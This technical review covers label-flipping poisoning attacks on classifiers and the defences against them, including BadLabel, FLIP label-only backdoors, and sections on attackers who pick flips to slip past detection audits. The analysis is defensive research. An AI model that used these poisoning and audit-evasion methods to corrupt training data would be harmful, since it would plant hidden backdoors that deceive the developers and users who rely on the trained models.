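A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. It lets some training examples fall inside the gap or on the wrong side, but each one adds a penalty. An example with a flipped label usually lands on the wrong side, so it pulls the boundary towards itself. In 2011, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked SVMs by searching for the labels that caused the most errors on separate data when flipped. In 2012, a team led by Han Xiao turned this search into a formal optimisation problem, and others extended it to other linear classifiers.

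Trying every combination of flips is infeasible even on tiny datasets, since there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 100. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) used a greedy search instead. The attacker flips one label, retrains the classifier, measures its loss on separate data and restores the label. After doing this for every label, the attacker keeps the flip that raised the loss most and repeats the process on the remaining labels. Choosing 20 flips out of 100 this way takes 1,810 training runs.

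One study attacked a linear classifier on three two-class problems: breast tumours, handwritten 1s and 7s, and spam. Each training set had 100 examples, and the results are averages over ten random splits of the data. Flipping 20 labels raised the error rate to 2.8 times its original level on the tumours, 6.0 times on the digits and 4.5 times on the spam.

Paudice and colleagues expected such an attack to flip mostly examples far from the boundary, where a mislabelled example is surrounded by many with the right label. Their sanitisation defence relies on this. For each training example, it finds the k most similar other examples. If the share of them with the most common label reaches a threshold, it gives the example that label.

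With the threshold at one half, this rule returned the error at 20 percent poisoning to about its clean level on the tumours and the spam, and to slightly above it on the digits. When no labels had been flipped, the rule made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels where the two classes overlap. The best k was larger when more labels were flipped. Paudice and colleagues chose k using 100 validation labels that the attacker couldn't change. The training set also had 100 labels, so a developer with that many trusted examples could have trained on them instead.

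### When the neighbours are wrong too

Majority relabelling works well if the flips are scattered. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples in two classes, k is 20, and an example's neighbours all belong to its own class. If 20 percent of the labels are flipped at random, the chance that 11 or more of the 20 neighbours have the wrong label is about 0.0006. Relabelling would therefore cut the number of wrong labels from 2,000 to about six, apart from those near the class boundary.

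If the attacker packs the same 2,000 flips into a region of 2,500 similar examples, 80 percent of the labels there are wrong, and the chance of a wrong majority among 20 neighbours is 99.7 percent. The rule would then keep nearly all the attacker's labels and flip nearly all of the 500 correct ones, raising the number of wrong labels from 2,000 to about 2,490.

Later experiments suggest that this happens in practice. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) compared their own defence with others, including the nearest-neighbour rule. In one dataset, Moon, the points form two interlocking crescents. They flipped the labels of the training points farthest from a straight boundary, which lie together at the outer edges. An SVM trained on the sanitised labels reached 82.3 percent accuracy with 15 percent of the labels flipped and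 77.1 percent with 20 percent flipped, exactly the same as an SVM without any defence.

On IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the sanitisation rule lowered accuracy from 85.8 percent to 70.6 percent when 40 percent of the labels were flipped. The flips targeted the reviews with the most influence on a trained model, and the rule used 1,000 neighbours for each review. Presumably many reviews had neighbours with mostly wrong labels.

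The accuracy lost on clean data also varies more than the first experiments suggested. On Moon with all labels correct, sanitisation lowered the SVM's accuracy from 96.8 to 88.1 percent with one setting but made no difference with two others.

### How BadLabel defeats small-loss selection

The greedy attack is far too slow for deep networks. Choosing 10,000 flips among the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 would take about 450 million training runs. BadLabel, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, needs only one. It trains a surrogate network, a stand-in for the victim's model, on the correct labels. Throughout training, it uses the network's outputs to track how plausible each possible label is for each image. It then selects the images that have a label that stayed among the least plausible, and gives each image that label.

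BadLabel tends to flip the labels of the images that are easiest to recognise. A blurred animal might be a cat or a dog, so no label can be ruled out completely, but a clear picture of a truck is certainly not a frog. The flipped labels are therefore far from the class boundaries, whereas human errors and simulated instance-dependent noise are mostly near them. Clear pictures of trucks also resemble one another and tend to get the same wrong label, so the wrong labels form clusters.

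This misleads small-loss selection, because the network fits the wrong labels first. If most of the clear trucks are labelled "frog", the network can learn that pattern quickly, because the pictures are easy and the labels agree. The trucks that keep their correct label are the unusual ones, which take longer to fit. On CIFAR-10 with 40 percent BadLabel noise, Zhang and colleagues found that the wrong labels tended to have smaller losses than the correct ones after five epochs. The two sets of losses then gradually became almost indistinguishable.

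Standard training shows the same reversal. With 40 percent symmetric flips, accuracy peaks at 79.9 percent and falls to 64.8 as the network memorises the wrong labels. With 40 percent BadLabel noise, it peaks at only 58.8 percent and ends at 55.7. The final accuracies differ by nine points but the peaks differ by 21, because with BadLabel there is hardly any early period in which the network has learned the correct labels but not the wrong ones, so stopping early helps little.

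The table gives the best accuracies on CIFAR-10. The BadLabel figures are averages over five runs, and the last row shows a defence that Zhang and colleagues designed against the attack.

| Method | Symmetric, 20% | BadLabel, 20% | Symmetric, 40% | BadLabel, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.2% | 76.8% | 79.9% | 58.8% |
| Co-teaching | 89.2% | 80.4% | 84.8% | 56.8% |
| ELR | 92.9% | 85.7% | 91.3% | 62.6% |
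| DivideMix | 96.2% | 84.8% | 95.1% | 58.4% |
| SOP | 96.2% | 85.0% | 95.6% | 66.3% |
| ProMix | 97.4% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 48.4% |
| Robust DivideMix | 95.5% | 92.1% | 94.8% | 86.7% |

With 20 percent of labels flipped by BadLabel, every method in the table still beats standard training. DivideMix has an error rate of 15.2 percent, eight points lower than standard training but four times as high as its own rate under symmetric flips. Worst-case theory allows an error rate of 40 percent at this noise rate, well above standard training's 23.2 percent, so BadLabel is damaging but not the worst possible attack.

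When 40 percent of the labels are flipped, the noisy-label methods lose most of their advantage over standard training. DivideMix scores 36.6 points lower than it does with symmetric flips and ProMix scores 48.6 points lower, which puts both below standard training. ELR and SOP remain slightly above it.

Unusually, ProMix loses only 2.4 points at 20 percent noise but has the lowest accuracy in the table at 40 percent. It is unclear why it does so well at the lower rate, and the result seems to depend on the network. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with DenseNet, a 40-layer network of a different design, ProMix reached only 85.3 percent accuracy at 20 percent BadLabel noise, slightly less than DivideMix and SOP.

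BadLabel sometimes does only slightly more damage than instance-dependent noise, which puts wrong labels on ambiguous examples near the class boundaries. On MNIST, standard training reached a best accuracy of 97.5 percent with 40 percent symmetric flips, 77.1 percent with simulated instance-dependent noise and 74.4 percent with BadLabel.

### Robust DivideMix

Robust DivideMix tries to make wrong labels stand out again before it sorts the examples by loss. It trains two networks normally for a few epochs, by which time they fit BadLabel's wrong labels better than the correct ones. It then shifts every label a small step in the direction that raises the loss. The recorded label starts with a score of 1 and all other classes with 0, and with cross-entropy the step adds

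−λ ln p

to each class's score, where p is the probability the network gives that class and λ is the size of the step. In the loss comparison that Zhang and colleagues plot, the class with the highest score then serves as the label.

Suppose there are three classes and λ is 0.5. A network has quickly learned the wrong label "frog" for a clear picture of a truck, and gives "frog" a probability of 98 percent and the other two classes 1 percent each. The step gives "frog" a score of 1.01 and the others 2.30 each, so one of the others replaces "frog" and the loss rises from 0.02 to 4.6. For an unusual truck with the correct label, the network gives "truck" 50 percent and the other classes 30 and 20 percent. Their scores are 1.35, 0.60 and 0.80, so the label stays "truck" and the loss stays at 0.69. The wrong label, which had the smaller loss before the step, now has the larger one.

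Robust DivideMix then keeps the labels with small losses and trains for one epoch as DivideMix does. In later epochs it goes back to ordinary losses, but checks each new split before using it. The procedure that fits two curves to the losses converges slowly when they no longer form two distinct groups, so Robust DivideMix keeps the previous split if the fit is slow.

Without this check, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent BadLabel noise fell from 92.1 to 75.2 percent, slightly below that of standard training. Removing the label shift lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points at 20 percent noise, but by 26.5 points at 40 percent.

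Zhang and colleagues' tables show other methods beating Robust DivideMix at 20 percent BadLabel noise, although they state that it had the highest accuracy at every rate. On CIFAR-10, ProMix was ahead by almost three percentage points. On CIFAR-100, Robust DivideMix reached 65.3 percent, slightly less than ordinary DivideMix, while ELR reached 68.2 percent and ProMix 69.8. RoG, a 2019 method that fits a separate statistical classifier to the network's internal features, reached 70.6 percent.

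RoG also led on CIFAR-100 at 40 percent noise, scoring 58.6 percent against 46.6 for Robust DivideMix. But the claim holds at 60 and 80 percent noise on both datasets, and at 40 percent on CIFAR-10, where Robust DivideMix was 20 points ahead of the next best method.

A bigger problem for users is choosing λ. The label shift treats labels that the network fits confidently as suspect, which helps only if the network fits the wrong labels first. If the flips are random, most of the labels it fits confidently are correct, so Zhang and colleagues used a λ of 0.2 for conventional noise on CIFAR-10. For BadLabel, they used 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 1 at noise rates of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. In the example with three classes, a λ of 0.2 would have left the label "frog" in place.

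The wrong λ can lower accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. With 40 percent BadLabel noise, accuracy was 86.7 percent at a λ of 0.8 and 70.3 percent at 0.2. Under symmetric flips, averaged over several noise rates, it was 74.5 percent at 0.8 and 86.5 percent at 0.2. A developer would therefore need to know roughly how many labels are wrong and whether an attacker chose them, or have enough trusted labels to find the best setting by trial. Zhang and colleagues list the tuning of λ as a limitation.

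Even with suitable settings, Robust DivideMix loses some accuracy on other kinds of noise. With asymmetric flips at a reported 40 percent, it reached 86.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.2 percent for DivideMix. On CIFAR-10N's Worst set of human labels, the two were almost equal, at 92.7 and 92.6 percent.

### Training against an opponent that flips labels

Robust DivideMix looks for signs of one particular attack. Adversarial training, a more general approach, attacks the model repeatedly while it learns. Developers have long used it to defend against small changes to images, and Bal and colleagues adapted it to flipped labels in a method called FLORAL.

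FLORAL trains a kernel SVM, which classifies a new input by a weighted vote of the training examples. With labels y of +1 or −1, the predicted class of an input x is the sign of

Σ αⱼ yⱼ exp(−γ ‖x − xⱼ‖²) + b.

Each example j counts toward its own label, and it counts more the closer it is to x and the larger its weight αⱼ. Training assigns each weight a value from zero to a fixed maximum. Examples well on the correct side of the boundary get a weight of zero, so a few examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine most predictions.

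Training is a game between the model and an opponent, played over many rounds. In each round, the opponent picks the examples with the largest weights and flips the labels of a random half. The model then adjusts its weights slightly to suit the altered labels. The aim is a model whose answers don't depend too heavily on a few labels. The random choice keeps the game from settling too early on a poor solution.

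A simpler attack would flip the labels that raise the model's loss most. Bal and colleagues rejected this approach because the largest losses come from examples far from the boundary, and they argue that an SVM handles such outliers fairly easily. That may be true of isolated outliers, but their own attack on Moon, which flips the points farthest from a straight boundary, lowers an ordinary SVM's accuracy by almost 20 points.

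The game is provably locally stable. If training starts close enough to an equilibrium and the steps are small enough, the weights converge to it. The theorem doesn't establish how accurate the model will be at that point.

The table shows the final accuracies on Moon, averaged over five runs with 500 training points each. The last column shows results for a small neural network with ordinary adversarial training, which alters the inputs instead of the labels.

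| Flipped labels | FLORAL | Plain SVM | Neural network | Network trained on altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| 5% | 96.6% | 95.7% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| 15% | 91.7% | 82.3% | 82.6% | 87.1% |
| 20% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 78.7% | 85.3% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 64.7% | 65.5% |

FLORAL loses almost no accuracy when the labels are correct, and it is nine points more accurate than a plain SVM when 15 or 20 percent of them are flipped. But flipping 20 percent still lowers its accuracy by ten points, and at that level the network trained on altered inputs is only 1.2 points behind.

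Part of FLORAL's gain comes from accidentally correcting poisoned labels. With two classes, flipping a poisoned label a second time restores the correct one, and Bal and colleagues found that FLORAL reversed 25 to 35 percent of the attacker's flips on the Moon dataset.

For the film reviews, they first fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to classify reviews as positive or negative, then used its internal features as inputs to the SVMs. The training set had 20,000 reviews, and the accuracies are again from the end of training.

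| Flipped labels | FLORAL | Plain SVM on the same features | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 10% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.3% |
| 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| 30% | 88.0% | 87.9% | 83.6% |
| 35% | 87.1% | 86.6% | 80.5% |
| 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 77.2% |

With 40 percent of the labels flipped, FLORAL beats RoBERTa by nine points, but the plain SVM is never more than about half a point behind FLORAL. Nearly all the gain therefore comes from replacing RoBERTa's output layer with an SVM on its features, and FLORAL's game adds very little. If RoBERTa's features were fine-tuned with correct labels, the SVMs also had an advantage that the victim of an attack would not have.

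Bal and colleagues also tested FLORAL on Moon and MNIST against three attacks from earlier work, including Paudice and colleagues' greedy attack, and report that FLORAL remained more accurate than the alternatives. They caution that it may perform worse against other attackers. Most of their experiments involve two classes, and the version for more classes needs a separate opponent for each class.

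### Poisoned labels in networks of linked examples

Some datasets consist of linked examples, such as scientific papers that cite one another. A graph neural network classifies each paper using its own features and those of the papers it is linked to. Usually only a few papers have labels, so each wrong label can affect predictions for many unlabelled papers.

Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, extended adversarial training to such data. Their method, CoLAT, relies on the fact that linked papers usually belong to the same field. It trains a second network, the detector, to represent each paper as a list of numbers. For two linked papers with similarity s between their representations, the detector's loss is

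1 − s if their labels match, and max(0, s − m) if they differ,

where m is a fixed margin. A paper's suspicion score is its average loss over all its links.

Suppose m is 0.5 and a physics paper has a similarity of 0.9 with each physics paper it is linked to. With the correct label, its score is 0.1. If an attacker relabels it as biology, all of its links count as mismatches and its score rises to 0.4. In each round, CoLAT takes the highest-scoring papers, gives each the label that raises the classifier's loss most, and trains the classifier on the result.

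Bissessur and colleagues tested CoLAT against attacks that use a simpler model in place of the graph network to choose which labels to flip. The table shows accuracies under two of these attacks on Cora ML, a set of machine-learning papers. NTK flips labels between two classes, while SMulti can flip labels among all the classes.

| Flipped labels | NTK, no defence | NTK, CoLAT | SMulti, no defence | SMulti, CoLAT |
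|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.8% | 83.1% | 75.9% | 82.3% |
| 10% | 64.7% | 77.7% | 66.7% | 78.8% |
| 20% | 53.8% | 66.9% | 49.3% | 74.7% |
| 30% | 46.3% | 53.4% | 35.6% | 67.4% |

With correct labels, accuracy was 82.7 percent without a defence and 83.8 percent with CoLAT. An attacker who flips a fifth of the labels can therefore lower an undefended model's accuracy by 29 to 33 points, much more than BadLabel lowers an image classifier's at the same rate. The number of flips is small, however, since ten percent of the labels in this dataset is only 28 papers.

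Bissessur and colleagues followed those 28 labels through one run against SMulti. CoLAT corrected 10 of them, moved 7 to a different wrong class and left 11 unchanged. It also flipped 13 labels that had been correct. This left the training set with 31 wrong labels instead of 28, but accuracy was 12 points higher than without a defence. The new wrong labels were evidently in less damaging places than the ones CoLAT had removed.

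Repeating the game also improves accuracy. When the detector corrected the labels once and the classifier then trained normally, accuracy under SMulti at 20 percent rose by about 8 points, compared with about 26 for the full method. Choosing papers by the classifier's own loss was weaker still, with a gain of about 5 points at 30 percent, compared with 31 when the detector's score was used. As with BadLabel, a large loss is a poor sign of a wrong label.

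CoLAT isn't always the best defence. On Citeseer, another citation dataset, PIGNN, a method for randomly flipped labels on graphs, reached 69.8 percent accuracy against SMulti with 20 percent of labels flipped. CoLAT reached 62.0 percent, barely more than with no defence. On a graph of about 169,000 papers, CoLAT made little difference with 5 or 10 percent of labels flipped, but at 30 percent it raised accuracy under NTK from 47.4 to 61.8 percent. CoLAT also depends on links between similar examples. On Actor, a dataset in which linked people often belong to different classes, it brought no gain against NTK and only four or five points against stronger SMulti attacks.

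### What the attacker has to know

All these attacks assume a well-informed attacker. Paudice and colleagues assume the attacker has the training data, knows the learning algorithm and has extra data to test each flip on. They call this unrealistic in practice but useful for studying the worst case. BadLabel requires less, since the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's model. The attacker still needs the training images, their correct labels and enough computing power to train a surrogate model.

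A firm that labels a whole dataset could easily meet these conditions. It has all the images, can work out the correct labels before changing any, and needs little compute to train one network on 50,000 small images. The surrogate needn't match the victim's model either. Zhang and colleagues used an 18-layer network to choose the flips for CIFAR-10. When the victim used a DenseNet, standard training with 20 percent BadLabel noise reached only 77.2 percent accuracy, compared with 87.7 percent under symmetric flips.

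The number of flips is a bigger obstacle. Zhang and colleagues warn that a small number of malicious labels could pose a serious threat, but the lowest rate they tested was 20 percent, or 10,000 labels, so their results don't show what BadLabel would do at the 2 or 3 percent that other researchers consider plausible. The experiments on Moon and Cora ML went down to 5 percent. At that rate, without a defense, the SVM lost about one point, the small neural network three, and the graph network six or seven.

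In other respects the tests may be too easy on the defences. BadLabel selects its flips by their effect on standard training, without considering the defence. An attacker who expected Robust DivideMix could look for flips that survive the label shift, and one who expected nearest-neighbour sanitisation could choose flips that lie closer together. Paudice and colleagues did not study attackers who coordinate their flips or attackers who try to avoid detection, leaving both to future work.

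Anyone who looked at the images mislabeled by BadLabel would notice the errors, because the attack targets clear pictures and gives each one the least plausible label. If 20 percent of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 20 images has a 99 percent chance of including at least one wrong label, and includes four on average. A developer who checked such a sample by hand would probably reject the dataset. To get past this check, an attacker would need to flip far fewer labels, or flip them on images that people also find hard to classify.

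## Flips that leave clean accuracy almost unchanged

The attacks in the previous section lower a model's overall accuracy, so anyone with correctly labelled test data can see the damage. An attacker who wants only certain inputs misclassified needs far fewer flips and can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. Developers could detect this damage by measuring the attack success rate, but only if they know which inputs the attacker is targeting.

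### How a whole class can disappear from view

Overall accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies, weighted by class size. Suppose a class makes up a share β of the test data and the model classifies a fraction r of it correctly. If the model starts misclassifying the whole class and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by βr, which is at most β.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) uses this bound to explain an attack on a classifier that identifies vehicles by their sound. The dataset has about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84 percent are cars and 2.7 percent trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 randomly chosen truck recordings as cars, which is 0.5 percent of the dataset but about a quarter of the 182 trucks in the training set. The model then classified 95.7 percent of the test trucks as cars, averaged over three runs. Overall accuracy was 87.6 percent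 with and without the flips, and by the bound it could have fallen by at most 2.7 points.

Dahme also added a small patch to the relabelled recordings as a backdoor trigger. The model misclassified 94.9 percent of trucks with or without the patch, so the flipped labels alone caused the errors.

A classifier that always answered "car" would be right 84 percent of the time, so the experiment's 87.6 percent accuracy is weak evidence of how well the model handles rare classes. Accuracy should also have dropped by about two points if the original model had recognised most trucks. It didn't, so either the original model already confused many trucks with something other than cars, or another class happened to improve. The paper also lists a run with 192 relabelled trucks, more than its training set contains. The bound is simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on the experiment.

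Measuring accuracy separately for each class would expose the attack on trucks if the test set has enough of them, but not the attack on hairless cats, which have no class of their own. Dahme recommends signing the label files cryptographically, so that any later change invalidates the signature. This protects stored labels from tampering, but it doesn't help if the labelling firm flips the labels before signing them.

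A noisy-label method can also leave a model unable to recognise a class without this showing in its overall accuracy. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions in eight classes, the largest 54 times the size of the smallest. With asymmetric flips at a reported 40 percent, co-teaching reached an overall accuracy of 68.1 percent but recognised no examples of three rare classes. Its per-class accuracies averaged 35.1 percent, compared with 53.6 percent for standard training. Judging by the per-class figures, standard training had an overall accuracy of about 57 percent, so a developer who compared overall accuracies would have chosen co-teaching.

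### A backdoor made of labels alone

Per-class accuracy doesn't reveal a backdoor, because the trigger doesn't appear in ordinary test data. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can install a backdoor by changing only training labels. The attack, FLIP, looks for label flips that affect training in roughly the way that images with the trigger would. The trained model then responds to the trigger, even though none of its training images contained it.

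The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a 32-layer network, averaged over ten runs. The trigger is a faint wave pattern across the whole image. Attack success is the share of truck images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

| Flipped labels | Noise rate | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 92.3% | 12.4% |
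| 300 | 0.6% | 92.1% | 54.9% |
| 500 | 1% | 91.7% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.7% | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.9% | 99.8% |

At a noise rate of 1 percent, the backdoor works 87 percent of the time and clean accuracy is 0.7 points lower. Birrell and Ebrahimi's cross-entropy models lost accuracy at about the same rate without any attacker, so a developer who noticed the drop would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

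The attack's success depends heavily on which labels are flipped. When Jha and colleagues relabelled randomly chosen trucks instead, they needed about ten times as many flips for a successful backdoor, and clean accuracy fell quickly. Success also depends on the trigger and the victim's network. With 1,500 flips, a trigger of three altered pixels succeeded only 29.9 percent of the time, and the wave pattern succeeded 69.5 percent of the time on VGG-19, a network of a different design. When the victim retrained only the last layer of a large pretrained model, the success rate was about 40 percent.

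A teacher model's labels can also pass a backdoor to a student model trained on clean images, which researchers had largely assumed couldn't happen. Teachers usually supply a probability for every class instead of a single label, which gives an attacker more to adjust. A version of FLIP that alters these probabilities transferred a backdoor and was stronger than the version that flips labels. With an ordinary backdoored teacher, the trigger worked on the student only 0.2 percent of the time.

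### Checking labels with features that never learned them

Many defences against backdoors examine a trained network's features, the numbers it computes for each image just before its final layer. Poisoned images often stand out in these features. But a network that has learned to label certain trucks as deer will have given those trucks deer-like features, so the deer labels may look correct.

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, an October 2026 preprint, Dey and Islam used FLIP to flip 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels, or 3 percent, so that the trained model would classify trucks with the trigger as deer. Clean accuracy fell from 92.6 to 89.5 percent, and attack success was 99.7 percent. They repeated the attack for three other pairs of classes, including dogs classified as cats.

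They then ran the same nearest-neighbour test on features from different networks. The test scores each image's label by how many of the image's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label.

Dey and Islam compared the results using AUROC, a standard score for rankings. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

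On the dog-to-cat attack, the test scored 0.546, barely better than guessing, when it used features from the network trained on the poisoned labels. It scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained on photographs without labels. DINOv2 was frozen, meaning it received no further training on the poisoned data.

The problem is that the poisoned network has fitted the flipped labels, not that features from an ordinary classifier are unsuited to this test. When Dey and Islam trained the same kind of network on the correct labels, the score rose to 0.995. That network is only a control, since a defender who had the correct labels wouldn't need to look for wrong ones.

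Frozen features help only if the test compares each image with its label. Activation clustering, an older defence, ignores individual labels and looks for a separate group of images within each class. Among the images labelled "cat", it scored 0.903 on the poisoned network's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's frozen features. Only the poisoned network has learned to group the mislabelled dogs together.

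### What remains after retraining

A defender needs a safer model, so Dey and Islam deleted the images with suspicious labels and retrained. The method that worked best, which they call a prototype audit, averages the DINOv2 features of all images with the same recorded label to get a prototype of the class. Flipped labels distort this average, so the audit drops the 20% of the class's images that lie farthest from it and averages the rest.

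An image's suspicion score is its similarity to the closest prototype minus its similarity to the prototype of its recorded label. Suppose an image of a dog has a similarity of 0.7 to the dog prototype, which is the closest, and 0.5 to the cat prototype. Its score is 0.2 if it is labeled "cat" and zero if it is labeled "dog". About 92 percent of the images in the dataset have a score of zero.

The main comparison is with SPECTRE, a 2021 defence that Jha and colleagues recommend against their own attack. For each class, SPECTRE estimates how the features of a model trained on the poisoned data normally vary, using statistics that a minority of odd images can't distort much. It then deletes the images that deviate most. The table gives averages over three runs.

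| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

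SPECTRE and the prototype audit both stop the truck-to-deer attack, but SPECTRE deletes more than three times as many images. It has to remove a fifth of every class because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker has targeted. To catch 90 percent of the flips, SPECTRE would delete 8,555 correctly labelled images, while the prototype audit would delete 69. If the defender knew the target class, SPECTRE would be roughly as efficient as the prototype audit on dogs and cats.

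The prototype audit also takes less compute than SPECTRE. Computing the DINOv2 features and scores adds about 8 percent to the compute needed to train the model once, while SPECTRE needs a complete extra training run to produce its features.

The attack still succeeds 24.3 percent of the time on the dog to cat pair. Some of these errors would occur without the attack, because a model trained on correct labels also classifies 6.1 percent of dogs with the trigger as cats. The other two pairs, car to truck and cat to dog, ended at 24.6 and 24.4 percent.

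Some dogs look so much like cats that the label "cat" wouldn't seem suspicious. Dey and Islam counted 265 such dogs, for which at least half of the 20 nearest images in DINOv2's feature space were cats. The equivalent count was 82 for cats relabelled as dogs, 72 for cars relabelled as trucks and zero for trucks relabelled as deer, the only attack that the audit removed completely. A defender can't compute this count from poisoned data, because it requires the correct labels. The evidence that the count predicts an attack's success is also limited. Of the 90 ordered pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, 29 have a count of zero, and the experiments cover only one of those.

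### Why loss and detection scores can mislead

Once a model is trained, the easiest way to look for wrong labels is to check which examples have a large loss. To catch 90 percent of the flips this way, Dey and Islam would have had to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images for the truck-to-deer flip and 29,393 for dog-to-cat. The network had trained for 200 epochs and fitted the flipped labels along with the others, so its losses differed little between the two.

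Dey and Islam tested only deleting suspect examples and retraining. They did not try relabelling those examples, giving them less weight or training with a robust loss. Their result also doesn't show how well co-teaching or DivideMix would do against FLIP, because those methods select examples during training, before the network has memorised them all.

They also compared several audits on the dog-to-cat attack, each using DINOv2 features and deleting the same number of images. Besides AUROC, they reported AUPRC, which is roughly the average precision over all possible cut-offs. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong.

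| Audit | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour test | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Neighbour test weighted by similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Prototype audit without trimming | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Prototype audit | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

The prototype audits have the lowest AUROC but produce by far the safest models. At an AUROC of 0.967, the average flipped label ranks below 3.3 percent of the correct ones. With 48,500 correct labels, that is 1,600 images, more than the total number of flips. Deleting 2,728 images can therefore remove mostly correctly labeled ones.

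In the prototype audit, the average flip ranks below about 2,400 correct labels, which is even worse. But a few flips with very low suspicion scores account for much of that average. Most of the others are near the top of the list, where the deletion removes them. AUPRC reflects this better than AUROC because it gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

Dey and Islam also point out that in both the neighbour pair and the prototype pair, the audit with the higher AUPRC leaves the worse model. Those differences are only about three points, and repeated runs of the prototype audit varied by about 2.5, so they may be due to chance. The gap between Confident Learning and the prototype audit is too large to be due to chance.

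A similar problem arises with real label errors. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tested three error detectors on a dataset of about 870,000 apps, used to predict which ones Google would remove from its store. At their default settings, the detectors flagged 392,954 apps in total, but all three agreed on only 7,598. Deleting each detector's suspects and retraining never improved the model. Flipping the labels of the 7,598 apps changed the AUROC from 0.7941 to 0.7935. An earlier run had shown a small gain, but it disappeared after the researchers fixed a leak between their training and validation data.

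### An attacker who knows the audit

The results so far assume an attacker who ignores the defence. Dey and Islam also tested an attacker who had the DINOv2 features and the defender's scoring code, and who chose only flips that scored low enough to escape deletion. When this attacker chose dog-to-cat flips to evade the prototype audit, the audit found 1.4 percent of them. The neighbour test, which had left a much stronger backdoor in the earlier comparison, found 58.5 percent of the same flips.

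The prototype score is easier to evade because it can take thousands of values, which lets an attacker find many flips just under a threshold. The neighbour score is a count out of 20, so it can take only 21 values. Under the same restriction, the attacker could place 579 flips below the prototype threshold but only five below the neighbour threshold.

Switching to an audit that the attacker hadn't targeted made little difference to the final model. In an experiment that deleted 5 percent of the data, the neighbour test caught 45.0 percent of the flips aimed at the prototype audit, while the prototype audit caught 28.4 percent. After retraining, attack success was 22.2 percent with the neighbour test and 24.2 percent with the prototype audit, but three runs are too few to confirm that difference. Deletion lowered attack success by only four or five points in either case.

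However, the restriction weakens the attack. Those figures imply that attack success would have been under 30 percent even without a defence, compared with 94.7 percent for the unrestricted attack. On truck to deer, where no flip looks natural, even a loose restriction reduced attack success from 99.9 to 1.7 percent. An audit can therefore limit the damage by forcing the attacker to use less effective flips, even if it then finds few of them. An attacker who could redesign the attack around the restriction might regain some of the lost success, since this one could only choose which labels to flip.

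### Frozen features at higher noise rates

Dey and Islam's paper is a preprint, and all its evidence comes from one dataset, one network design, four class pairs and a noise rate of 3 percent. They also tried a corner-patch trigger, placing the patch in one corner instead of all four. It succeeded only 32.4 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent in the original work, so they drew no conclusions from it.

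With 3 percent of the labels flipped, about 1,400 of the 5,000 dog images were mislabelled, so a mislabelled dog usually still had many correctly labelled neighbours. An attacker who could flip 20 percent of the labels could mislabel two whole classes. The neighbour test and the prototype audit would then fail in the same way that nearest-neighbour sanitisation fails against clustered flips, even with better features.

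Li and Wang tested random flips at rates of 10 to 20 percent, training small classifiers on frozen DINOv2 features of the skin-lesion photographs. Their filter first trains a linear classifier on all the data and keeps the images whose recorded label matches its prediction. They then train a larger classifier on those images and repeat the filtering to select the images for the final classifier. The table gives the average of the eight per-class accuracies over five runs.

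| Flips | Standard training | Agreement filter | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Symmetric, 10% | 58.3% | 61.5% | 63.2% |
| Symmetric, 20% | 53.9% | 58.4% | 59.2% |
| Asymmetric, 10% | 63.8% | 64.0% | 59.4% |
| Asymmetric, 20% | 61.2% | 61.7% | 46.8% |

The filter adds 4.5 points at 20 percent symmetric noise. When the flips are asymmetric, it adds only half a point, which is less than the variation between runs. If flips between similar classes remove nearly all the benefit, flips chosen by an attacker could well do the same.

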